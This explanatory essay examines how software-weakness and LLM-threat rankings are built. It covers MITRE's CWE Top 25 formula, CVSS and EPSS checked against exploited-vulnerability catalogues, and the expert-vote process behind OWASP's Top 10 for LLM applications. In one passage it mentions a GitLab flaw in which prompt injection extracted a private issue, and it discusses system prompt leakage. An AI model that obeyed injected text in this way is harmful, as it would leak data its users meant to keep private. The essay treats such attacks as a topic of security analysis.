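Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020), a group led by NIST researchers, showed in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* that severity has little effect on MITRE's ranking. They ran MITRE's formula on the 17,308 CVE records of 2019, which covered 124 weaknesses. They then ranked the same weaknesses by frequency alone and by severity alone, and compared the top lists at every length. MITRE's list never differed from the frequency list by more than three entries, but differed from the severity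 list by as many as 23. MITRE's top 20 were exactly the 20 most frequent weaknesses and included only one of the ten most severe.

The formula multiplies two numbers, one based on a weakness's record count and the other on its average severity. The counts mostly determine the order because they vary much more. On MITRE's 2019 list, the highest record count was 20 times the lowest, while the highest average severity was only 1.6 times the lowest. Galhardo and colleagues found a smaller problem in the normalization. MITRE scales the averages by the lowest and highest scores of individual records. Averages are less extreme than single scores, so they fill only part of the range from 0 to 1.

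The proposed correction changes both parts:

corrected frequency = ln(ln(records for this weakness)) ÷ ln(ln(most records for any weakness))

corrected severity = (average for this weakness − lowest average) ÷ (highest average − lowest average)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and weaknesses with only one or two records get a frequency of 0. Taking the logarithm twice shrinks the gaps between large counts. In the invented example, if 3 and 9.5 are now the lowest and highest averages, A gets 0.976 × 0.385 × 100 = 37.5 and B gets 0.832 × 0.923 × 100 = 76.8, so their order reverses.

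The researchers published two top 20 lists, one for broad classes and one for specific weaknesses, so that parent weaknesses would not be ranked against their own children. SQL injection came first among the specific weaknesses. Deserialization of untrusted data, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered, came second, up from 23rd on MITRE's 2019 list. Cross-site scripting, second on MITRE's list, dropped off because its average severity was only 5.83, even though it had the most records of any specific weakness, 1,571. Some of the changes in rank come from the data rather than the new formula, since the researchers used a later year of data and added the records of child weaknesses to their parents.

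Galhardo and colleagues are right about MITRE's formula, but their correction arguably gives too little weight to the number of records. With their correction, B in the invented example would still outrank A, which has 5,000 records, even if B had only 12. Their own list ranks a type of arithmetic error with 18 records 20th and omits cross-site scripting.

Ranking by expected harm means multiplying a count by average damage, and gives no reason to shrink the count. A has ten times as many records as B, so B should rank higher only if its typical flaw does more than ten times as much damage. The double logarithm lowers that requirement to about 1.2 times. MITRE's version has a problem with severity. It gives B only 2.4 times A's value because CVSS scores have a ceiling and don't measure money lost. Actual losses might differ by a factor of two or a thousand. Galhardo and colleagues acknowledge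 that there is no ground truth for how to combine frequency and severity, so neither formula can be called the correct one.

MITRE accepted the criticism but did not adopt the correction. In the *2021 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2021), it conceded that the criticism "seems to apply" and gave the example of cross-site scripting, which ranked second despite having the lowest average severity of the 40 weaknesses published that year. MITRE said it might choose a new metric for 2022. Instead, its *Supplemental Details* (2022) described a trial of the corrected formula, in which several weaknesses on the standard list fell more than ten places, and called for more analysis. MITRE also added the formula's bias toward frequency to its list of limitations. The formula has not changed since, and cross-site scripting ranked first in 2024 and 2025.

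### From records to weaknesses

Counts mostly determine the ranking, so the choice of which weakness to file each record under, which MITRE calls mapping, matters a great deal. The bodies that issue CVE records, mostly software vendors and security organizations, can supply mappings. Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database also add mappings, and MITRE's team corrects some before each edition.

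The mistakes follow a few patterns. Some records list a consequence instead of a cause. "Exposure of Sensitive Information" is a common choice for any flaw that leaks data, although more than 300 different weaknesses can have that effect. Other records list a broad class when a specific weakness would fit. In 2022, MITRE moved over 150 records from general command injection to operating system command injection after reviewing them. Many advisories don't contain enough detail to identify the weakness, and even MITRE's analysts sometimes choose different weaknesses for the same record.

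Correcting the mappings can move an entry further than a change in software plausibly would. For the 2021 edition, MITRE's team looked especially closely at the four highest-ranking broad classes. In one year, the memory-error class CWE-119 fell from fifth to 17th, information exposure from seventh to 20th and privilege management from 22nd to 29th, while input validation fell only from third to fourth. MITRE suggested that its choice of what to recheck may have affected the rankings.

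The 2025 edition covers 39,080 CVE records published between June 1, 2024 and June 1, 2025. Automated checks flagged 9,468 of them, or 24 percent, because their CWE mapping was too abstract or differed from what keywords in the description suggested. In August 2025, MITRE asked the 281 bodies that had issued the flagged records to review them. Of these bodies, 170 replied, covering 2,459 records, about a quarter of those flagged.

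MITRE's team then worked on some of the remaining records. The most prolific issuer, with 1,884 flagged records, had often listed both a specific weakness and its parent, so the same flaw counted twice. MITRE deleted the parents. It also reviewed 738 records that it had issued itself because no other body was available. These and the answered records total 5,081, leaving about 4,400 flagged records for which MITRE describes no review.

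For the first time, reviewers also had suggestions from a language model, through a tool built by Chris Madden of Yahoo. MITRE found the suggestions a good starting point and thought the tool sometimes picked up details in linked references that a human would have missed. MITRE did not report how often the suggestions were right.

The largest change was to the set of weaknesses that could appear. Until 2024, MITRE converted every mapping to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, replacing any weakness outside the set with its nearest ancestor in it. In 2025 it kept the mappings as they were and ranked 571 weaknesses. As a result, privilege management dropped from 15th to 29th. It had 219 records, but would have had 633 with its child weaknesses included, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). Four entries on the list were eligible for the first time, including heap-based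 buffer overflow at 16th. Its records had previously counted toward out-of-bounds write, which fell from second to fifth, probably partly because of the new counting.

The top four weaknesses in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) were cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery and missing authorization. Records for cross-site scripting alone had increased by more than 3,000 in a year. Neither the ranking nor the number of records measures attacks. MITRE publishes a separate list based on vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

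### The limits MITRE acknowledges

MITRE acknowledges gaps and biases in its data. CVE typically leaves out flaws in custom software, in online services, and in products whose makers fix the problem before release. The ranking also excludes records without enough detail to identify a weakness, including at least 2,507 CVEs from 2020 and 2021. A large vendor that writes mostly in the programming language C will raise the ranking of weaknesses typical of C. Researchers and their tools also find some weaknesses much more easily than others.

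MITRE argues that including severity partly offsets the bias toward particular vendors and languages. The NIST results make this doubtful, since severity hardly affects which weaknesses get onto the list.

To address the bias against design flaws, MITRE suggested instead measuring the percentage of products with at least one record of a given weakness. This resembles OWASP's incidence rate, but it would not help with products that never get a CVE record.

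### Where prompt injection stands

Prompt injection got its own entry, CWE-1427, on November 19, 2024, according to CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024), when the period covered by the 2025 list was almost half over. A public index of CWE-1427 records lists only one from that period, a flaw in the code-hosting platform GitLab that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. If one record was the lowest count in the dataset, as seems likely, the normalized frequency was (1 − 1) ÷ (highest count − 1) = 0, so the score was zero however severe the flaw. The NIST correction would also have given zero.

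A few more records would hardly change this. Even if all 19 records that GCVE lists under prompt injection had appeared in one year with the maximum severity, prompt injection would score no more than 0.6, because cross-site scripting has at least 3,000 records a year. The last entry on the 2021 list scored 3.58. Under the NIST correction, 19 records would get about half of the maximum frequency score, and the rank would depend mainly on severity.

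The low count is weak evidence that prompt injection is rare or harmless. Prompt injection fits the CVE format badly and is often a design flaw, so MITRE's counts tend to understate it. Many LLM applications are online services or internal tools, which seldom get CVE records. Analysts may also still be filing prompt injection flaws under older headings. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* places CWE-1427 under command injection, and before 2025 MITRE's conversion would have automatically moved CWE-1427 records up to that heading.

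Other flaws in AI products do count toward the Top 25, but under ordinary names. If an AI coding assistant has a command injection flaw, its record raises the score of command injection, and nothing on the list shows that AI was involved. In April 2026, MITRE added a view of the catalogue that gathers AI-related weaknesses, with one category for general software weaknesses that also appear in AI products. MITRE also has a working group looking for AI weaknesses that the catalogue doesn't yet cover. More precise entries should make records easier to file correctly. But MITRE no longer counts a specific weakness's records toward its parent entry, so splitting prompt injection into several entries would divide an already small count and make each entry rank lower.

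## Ranking vulnerabilities by observed attacks

MITRE and its critics at NIST could not settle which Top 25 formula was right, because nobody knows the true order of weaknesses. Individual vulnerabilities allow a better check, since security companies and government agencies record which ones attackers exploit. Anyone can take a ranking from a given day, wait a few months and count how many of the exploited vulnerabilities were near the top. Researchers have run this test on two scores that companies use to decide what to patch first, one designed by experts and one produced by a statistical model from records of past attacks.

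### CVSS, the severity score

CVSS, the expert-designed score, supplies the severity half of MITRE's formula. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. An analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside their control, what privileges they need, and whether a victim has to do something, such as open a file. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component.

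Each value has a fixed weight. If the damage can't spread, version 3.1 combines the weights like this:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10

A flaw scores 9.8, which counts as "critical", if anyone can exploit it over the network with no special conditions, privileges or help from a victim, and it does the maximum damage on all three counts. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, and its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. If a victim has to click on something, the last exploitability weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8, which counts as "high".

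Analysts often disagree about choices like this one. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS professionally to score four vulnerabilities each. One was a flaw in Google Chrome that could lead a victim to unknowingly download malicious code. About 70 percent classed it as a network attack and 30 percent as a local one. For a similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60 percent chose local and 40 percent network. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68 percent of them gave severity ratings that differed from their earlier ones.

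The researchers deliberately chose metrics that practitioners find awkward, so raters probably disagree less about vulnerabilities in general. But the study also covered common flaws, including examples of the top three weaknesses in MITRE's 2022 list. More training might not help much, since errors depended more on the metrics than on the raters' experience or knowledge of the documentation. Although 85 percent of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, 80 percent found it useful.

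FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk. A score covers how easy an attack would be and how much technical damage it would do, but not how many systems are exposed, whether anyone is attacking them, or what the damage would cost.

### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, began publishing its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in November 2021. The directive that created it, CISA's *BOD 22-01*, also requires federal agencies to fix the listed flaws. According to SecurityWeek, CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch.

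Few vulnerabilities qualify for CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to Edgescan's *What the 2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report Tells Us* (2026). CISA added 246 of them that year, while 48,185 new CVE records appeared. A public dashboard, 7h3ram's *threatbook* (2026), showed 1,585 entries on April 30, 2026. An entry shows that an attack happened, but not how many victims there were.

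### EPSS, a forecast of attacks

The KEV catalogue lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the main inputs to EPSS: the vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions of it online and any publicly available exploit code. The model learns from past attacks how to weight each input, and it recalculates every score daily.

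The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on June 15, 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which trains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 got 0.633 in its own test, while version 4 got 0.514 on the same data. Random guessing would get about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

### Early tests of severity against attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested CVSS with a case-control design, the kind of study that linked smoking to lung cancer. Their cases were 1,277 vulnerabilities that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in real attacks. They drew 400 random samples from the National Vulnerability Database, matched to the cases by type of impact, and checked whether vulnerabilities with a CVSS score of 6 or more were more likely to be among the cases than those with lower scores.

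Attackers exploited higher-scoring flaws more often than the others, but the difference was too small to make the score a good patching rule. In a typical sample, they had exploited 5 percent of the higher-scoring flaws and 1.4 percent of the others. Patching every flaw that scored 6 or higher would have covered about 92 percent of the exploited flaws, but also about 76 percent of the flaws that Symantec had never seen in an attack.

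Allodi and Massacci measured the benefit of the rule as the difference between the two exploitation rates, which was about 3.5 percentage points. For flaws included in exploit kits, which are ready-made attack packages that criminals sell, the rates were 82 and 20 percent, a difference of 62 points. Severity was therefore much more informative when there was evidence that criminals were interested in a flaw. A journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), followed a year later.

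Later tests usually report a rule's coverage, or recall, which is the share of exploited flaws it selects, and its efficiency, or precision, which is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compared CVSS and EPSS using attacks recorded over the following 30 days. A rule of patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more selected 50.7 percent of all CVEs, with 74.6 percent coverage and about 6 percent efficiency. An EPSS threshold with roughly the same coverage selected 6 percent of CVEs, with 47 percent efficiency.

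That is a very large advantage, but the company tested its own model against the kind of attack data the model learns from. The test also included old flaws, and Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that 38 percent of exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago. It is easy to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw they used last month. New flaws are a harder test because they have no such history.

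### Patching 1,919 flaws under each rule

The latest published comparison, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026), is of this harder kind. It reconstructs the scores that the CVEs published between March 17 and December 31, 2025 had 30 days after publication. Removing the flaws already in the KEV catalogue left 38,368. Over the next 180 days, CISA added 40 of these to the catalogue.

Suppose a company can patch 1,919 of the 38,368 flaws, or 5 percent. If it picked them at random, it would catch two of the 40 on average.

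Under the CVSS rule, the company starts with the highest scores. The first 241 flaws score above 9.8 and include three of the 40. The next 3,743 all score exactly 9.8, the score for the simple worst case calculated earlier, and include six of the 40. The company has room for only 1,678 of these 3,743 flaws, and CVSS provides no basis for choosing among them. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke the tie by taking the oldest first, which caught two of the six, for a total of five. Other ways of breaking the tie could have produced a total anywhere from three to nine.

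Under the EPSS rule, the company patches the 1,919 flaws with the highest predicted probability and catches 16 of the 40. Ties don't change this count, because none of the seven flaws that share the cutoff score is among the 40.

The researchers repeated the comparison for flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, again with a 5 percent budget.

| | CVSS, 2025 | EPSS, 2025 | CVSS, early 2026 | EPSS, early 2026 |
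|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws patched | 1,919 | 1,919 | 758 | 758 |
| Later KEV entries caught | 5 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Coverage | 12.5% | 40.0% | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| Efficiency | 0.26% | 0.83% | 0.53% | 0.40% |

CVSS was slightly ahead in 2026, but with only 11 outcomes this means little. Breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anything from one to five. The 2025 result is more reliable, since EPSS would have won however ties were broken. Both periods predate version 5, so these results don't show how the current model performs on new flaws.

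Adding the expert score gained almost nothing over using a longer EPSS list, though EPSS already uses the CVSS metrics as an input. In 2025, patching every flaw that either rule selected would have meant patching 3,570 flaws and would have caught 19 of the 40. Patching the top 3,837 flaws on the EPSS list alone would have caught 20.

Both scores for one flaw, CVE-2025-68613, changed within 30 days of its publication. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS probability of 3.5 percent, and both rules selected it. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had published a CVSS score of 8.8, which put the flaw below the CVSS cutoff, and its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8 percent. CISA added it to the catalogue on March 11, 2026.

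### Which weaknesses attackers use

MITRE has applied the same idea to types of weakness. It took the 182 CVE records from its 2025 dataset that were also in the KEV catalogue and ranked their weaknesses with the Top 25 formula. *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* shows large changes from the Top 25 order. Operating system command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine, rose from ninth to first, and missing authentication for a critical function rose from 21st to fourth. Cross-site scripting fell from first to tenth, and SQL injection, second in the Top 25, dropped out of the top ten.

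The formula was the same, so the difference comes from the choice of records. MITRE suggests that scanning tools may find some weaknesses more easily, and that attackers prefer flaws that are easy to exploit or that give them something valuable, such as the ability to run their own code. The 2011 voters have a mixed record by this measure, because they ranked command injection second but SQL injection first.

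Small changes in the data could alter the exact ranks. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* explains that the list stops at ten because the weakness in 11th place had only four records, and from there down a single record could change the order. Cross-site scripting's fall from first place is too large for one or two records to explain, but the gap between eighth and ninth place, for example, may not reflect a real difference.

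The choice of records matters more now that disclosures of flaws are rising so fast. Empirical Security reports that disclosures more than tripled in 2026 and that the number of exploited flaws did not rise as fast. AI tools find some of the new flaws, but APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes the increase to cleared backlogs and closer scrutiny of open-source projects. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery, of which 1.3 percent had confirmed attacks. More AI-assisted discoveries would strengthen the Top 25's bias toward flaws that are easy to find.

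### What attack data leave out

Attacks enter the data only if someone is looking for them, and counts differ widely between sources. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that when the KEV catalogue had 1,513 entries, the security company VulnCheck had 4,599 on its own list. Empirical Security sees evidence of attacks on about 12,000 vulnerabilities every month. This difference in counts is probably one reason why EPSS had 47 percent efficiency in Empirical Security's test and under 1 percent in the test by Martinuz and Ceravolo, who counted only new KEV entries.

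Some attacks are also harder to detect. MITRE gives the example of cross-site request forgery, which is third in the Top 25 but absent from the exploited top ten. Part of such an attack happens outside the defender's network, and the request that arrives looks valid. If sensors regularly miss a type of attack, EPSS will rank the flaws behind it too low, and a test that uses the same sensors won't reveal the mistake. Outsiders can't easily check for this because FIRST doesn't release the model's underlying data or code.

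EPSS predicts attacks but, like a plain incident count, it also leaves out the damage they do. This matters for power grids. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian grid that hackers attacked in 2015. They note that substation devices get very low EPSS scores because criminals would struggle to make money from attacking them.

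Finally, the method needs a numbered vulnerability and a long record of outcomes. The number sometimes comes too late. Koscinski and colleagues, cited by Hellsten and colleagues, found that more than 22 percent of the exploited flaws they studied had no EPSS score before exploitation. Recorded outcomes are scarce even for ordinary software, as the 11 KEV entries from early 2026 show.

### Which AI threats can be ranked this way

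Conventional flaws in AI products meet these conditions fairly well. A command injection flaw in a coding assistant can get a CVE number, an EPSS score and, if attackers use it, a place in the KEV catalogue. Attackers target such products. VulnCheck's report, which covers 495 vulnerabilities first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, describes model-building tools, AI gateways and workflow automation as a new attack surface.

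Prompt injection mostly fails to meet the conditions for this kind of ranking. It seldom gets a CVE number, and where it has no patch or other clear remedy, CISA's rules would keep it out of the agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, however many attacks there were. Many attacks probably also go undetected, because a malicious instruction in an email or web page is ordinary text, and recognizing it requires knowing what the application was supposed to do. There are also far too few cases to learn from. Cyentia found that attackers have been seen exploiting about 6 percent of all published vulnerabilities. At that rate, about one of the 19 vulnerabilities that GCVE lists under prompt injection would have been seen exploited.

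Excessive agency and misinformation are even further from qualifying, since neither normally gets a CVE number. Some attacks and failures of these kinds appear in AI incident databases, which don't require a CVE number.

OWASP could still test its list by keeping the order fixed for a year and then comparing it with the harm that followed. But the 2026 edition had only 20 candidate threats, so each edition would provide 20 data points, whereas a single test of EPSS uses tens of thousands of CVEs.

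## The first OWASP lists for language-model applications, built on expert votes

Companies started adding language models to their products in large numbers only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. When OWASP began its first list for LLM applications in 2023, there were hardly any recorded attacks with which to build or test a ranking. OWASP therefore relied on discussion and votes, and did so again for the second edition.

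### From a ChatGPT draft to the 2023 list

In the spring of 2023, Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, collected research papers and blog posts on the security of language models and used ChatGPT to summarize them. As he describes in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he then gave ChatGPT a few examples from the web list and asked it to draft a similarly formatted top ten for LLMs. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, his colleague at Contrast and the author of the first web list, without telling him that it was mostly machine-generated. Williams thought it was better than most first attempts and told him to propose an OWASP project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, this version 0.1 took Wilson a weekend.

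Wilson wanted to publish within eight weeks because he expected the technology to be entirely different a year later. In the second week, he said in *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, an episode of The Application Security Podcast, that 260 people had joined the working group and 170 had attended the kickoff call. According to OWASP, the volunteers brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting.

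OODA Loop reports that the team judged how critical each threat was by its sophistication and its relevance to how people use LLM tools. Relevance is close to exposure, the first factor in expected harm. Sophistication is harder to justify, since few people may be able to carry out a sophisticated attack.

OWASP (2023) published its first public draft, version 0.5, on July 1. The release candidate, version 0.9 (2023), merged two entries, apparently the ones on plugins and permissions, and added model theft, which had just missed the first draft. Teams of at least 12 experts examined each entry, but the first five stayed in the same order from version 0.5 to the final list in August: prompt injection, insecure output handling, training data poisoning, denial of service and supply chain. Some of that order may reflect anchoring on ChatGPT's draft, and a comparison with version 0.1 could help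 show whether it does.

### Members and ballots

OWASP credits the 2023 list to nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. The larger number probably counts everyone in the project's main Slack channel, which had just under 500 members according to Wilson in Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023). Joining takes no special expertise or effort. In ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, Rock Lambros explained that most of the project's groups have no approval process, and Sandy Dunn, who later led its checklist for security chiefs, said she started as "kind of a lurker". OWASP mentions the rounds of voting in its account of the 2023 list but not how many people voted.

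When OWASP has reported how many people responded to a survey, the number has been much smaller than its membership. Mello's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* reports just over 100 responses to a survey in early 2024 on what the next edition should cover. About 29 people answered the survey behind the 2026 list, roughly one for every thousand members of OWASP's wider generative AI project, which had more than 30,000 members by September 2026. Twenty-nine well-chosen experts could still produce a better ranking than thousands of people, but the size of the membership doesn't show how good the ranking is.

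### Two rounds of voting for the 2025 edition

OWASP (2024) planned more stages for the second edition. Members would vote on the existing entries in April 2024, propose new ones until mid-June and vote on the proposals in the second half of June. The team would then merge and cut entries before a final vote on the ranking.

OWASP had 34 candidate entries in June, according to its June newsletter (2024). Three were rewrites of existing entries, and others overlapped. Two dealt with leaks of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and two with runaway use of computing resources. OWASP's July newsletter (2024) linked to the raw votes and reported that prompt injection had very high priority and that agents and attacks on system prompts had become more important. The newsletter's editor, Krishna Sankar, proposed spreading the system prompt problem over three existing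 entries, but it ended up with its own entry.

By late September, OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) listed eight continuing entries and four new candidates. The new candidates were backdoor attacks, insecure design, system prompt leakage and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Sankar led the RAG entry and asked readers of the September newsletter (2024) to vote for it. Such campaigning makes the result a less independent measure of what practitioners think, though it is normal in an election.

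The final ballot closed on October 15. It had 12 candidates, and each voter could choose up to ten (OWASP, 2024). If these were the 12 from late September, voters mainly decided which two to leave out, and backdoor attacks and insecure design lost their separate entries. RAG took eighth place as "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". The team had also dropped the entry for insecure plugin design before the vote. Dunn says it became part of supply chain, while model theft became part of "Unbounded Consumption", the successor to denial of service.

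Data seem to have had little influence on the order. OWASP asked for data in May and June 2024, and Wilson had told Mello that the new version would focus much more on data. But he had also found that CVE descriptions were poorly suited to recording LLM risks. Lambros and Wilson later described the 2025 order simply as aggregated practitioner votes. In its notes, ITSPmagazine attributes some of the reordering to "real-world impact", which probably means the voters' impressions of it.

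### How ballots become an order

The same opinions can produce different rankings depending on how the organizers count them. In this invented example, five voters score three threats from 1 to 10. The brackets show how each voter's scores rank the threats.

| | Data poisoning | Data leak | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 9 (1st) | 8 (2nd) | 5 (3rd) |
| Voter 2 | 9 (1st) | 8 (2nd) | 4 (3rd) |
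| Voter 3 | 8 (1st) | 7 (2nd) | 5 (3rd) |
| Voter 4 | 2 (3rd) | 9 (1st) | 4 (2nd) |
| Voter 5 | 3 (3rd) | 9 (1st) | 6 (2nd) |
| Mean score | 6.2 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Median rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Votes, if each voter picks two | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The data leak has the highest mean score, but data poisoning has the best median rank (the middle of a threat's five ranks) because three of the five voters ranked it first. The median is not affected by how narrowly those three preferred it or how low the other two scored it.

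If the scores were proportional to expected harm, the mean would be better, because larger differences in harm should count for more. But a 9 from one voter may mean the same as a 6 from another, and using ranks removes that problem. The median also limits the effect of a voter who gives extreme scores to help a favorite. In a small group, one changed score can still alter the result. If voter 3 gave the data leak 9 instead of 7, the data leak would come first by median rank too.

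Picking favorites, as in the final vote for the 2025 list, gives even less information about order. With ten picks among 12 candidates, a threat that every voter considers the worst gets the same number of votes as one that every voter puts tenth. This kind of vote works for deciding which two candidates to drop, but it is a poor way to rank the other ten. OWASP's call for votes asked people to choose their "Top 10 favorites" and did not mention putting them in order. Unless the voting form asked for an order, small differences in which candidates voters left out could have decided many of the positions.

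The result also depends on who votes and what the organizers ask. In Gartner's informal, undated poll, *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, 169 people chose which of the 2023 entries worried them most for the immediate future, and they could evidently choose more than one. Insecure output handling came first with 40 percent, while prompt injection, which was first on OWASP's list, came seventh with 13 percent. The participants may have known less about LLMs than OWASP's contributors, or they may have been thinking about what their own companies were running at the time.

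### Harang's criticism of the 2025 list

Before voters can rank threats, they have to agree on what each entry means. Rich Harang, an LLM security specialist, contributed to the previous edition of the list but not the 2025 one. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025), he was glad the list existed and praised its entries on prompt injection and output handling, but he went through the others in detail and thought several were muddled.

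Harang's broadest complaint was that names, threats and remedies did not match. "Sensitive Information Disclosure" combined leaks of training data with leaks of what users type in, which have different causes. One suggested remedy was homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted. That protects users from whoever runs the model, but it doesn't stop someone who can send the model prompts from extracting data. For "System Prompt Leakage", Harang argued that the real danger is the developer's belief that the prompt will stay secret. Developers should treat it as public and put every security control outside the model.

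Other entries overlapped. Harang could not adequately distinguish data poisoning from supply chain, and he thought the contents of "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" could be divided among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. He also thought the poisoning entry lacked the most important remedy, controlling who can change the training data. He wrote that misinformation is "not really strictly a security issue", though users and developers need to know about it.

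Two months earlier, Wilson had already defended overlaps between entries. In OWASP's November newsletter (2024), he said they had never bothered him because he saw the list as a way to get people thinking about risks, not as a set of mutually exclusive categories. Including misinformation also fit the project's aims, since OWASP wanted the new edition to cover users' safety and trust as well as security. Wilson had been surprised by how many security people asked for advice on safety and bias. Lambros thought the misinformation entry reflected how much people had come to depend on AI for content and decisions.

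That defense is reasonable for a document meant to raise awareness, but it works less well for a ranking. Two voters who give "Sensitive Information Disclosure" the same score may have different leaks in mind, and poisoned training data from an outside supplier could count toward either of two entries. Lambros and Wilson ran into this problem when they sorted incidents for the 2026 list. Only about one in eight of the incidents their classifier filed under vector and embedding weaknesses belonged there, and the classifier often confused that category with data poisoning.

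### Entries with little incident evidence

Much of the first list described attacks that researchers had shown to be possible. The denial-of-service entry in the July 2023 draft had two references, an academic paper on inputs that make neural networks use more energy and a social media post about a setting in LangChain, a library for building LLM applications. The supply chain entry had firmer support, including reports of a ChatGPT data breach and a compromised component in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

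Evidence for some entries was still thin three years later. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many incidents their data missed for data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, or unbounded consumption, so the expert vote alone determined their 2026 positions. Public evidence for these entries was probably no better when voters put them on the earlier lists.

All ten entries from 2025, including these three, are on the 2026 list, though some have changed names since 2023. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives the full 2026 order.

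| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (denial of service in 2023) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (overreliance in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | – | 7 | 8 |
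| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Unbounded consumption fell from fourth to tenth and then rose to sixth, although no incident count supported either move. The entry had become broader by 2025, which one might expect to raise its rank. Voters may have learned about the threat from their own work, but a change in who voted or in how OWASP counted the votes could also explain the moves. Poisoning and vector weaknesses each moved only one place between 2025 and 2026, perhaps because voters anchored on the earlier ranking.

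### A separate list for agents

Two of the 34 candidates in 2024 concerned AI agents, but neither got its own entry in the 2025 edition. The closest entry was excessive agency. OWASP had a separate group working on agents, and in December 2025 it published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

Numbering the entries doesn't by itself make this list a ranking by risk. OWASP's 2004 web list also had ten entries, in no particular order. A company that wants to fix the worst problem first would need to know whether ASI01 comes first because experts scored it highest, because it has caused the most incidents, or because it is the natural place to start explaining.

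OWASP's agentic group has also collected incidents, and a side check for the 2026 LLM list used 46 of them. Lambros and Wilson classified these incidents under the LLM list's categories and reproduced only 26 percent of the label assignments. They call this corroboration, but such a low rate is weak support and suggests that the category chosen for an agent incident depends heavily on who classifies it. The collection is also curated, so selection bias makes its counts a poor guide to which attacks are most common.

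## How 6,639 incidents were turned into a ranking for the 2026 list

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications was the first with enough incident data to influence decisions. He and Lambros ranked the candidate threats by recorded incidents, and the final order combined that ranking with a vote by practitioners. Lambros and Wilson call their analysis exploratory, and it is not an official OWASP document.

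### Four databases and 20 threats

The analysis started with 7,714 records from four public databases. CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV (which covers open-source packages) catalogue software flaws. AIAAIC collects reports of harm and controversy involving AI. Removing 1,075 records without a usable label left 6,639, made up of 6,297 security records from the first three databases and 342 harm records from AIAAIC. Security records are typically advisories or patch notes, while harm records are typically news summaries, for example of a deepfake or a discriminatory algorithm.

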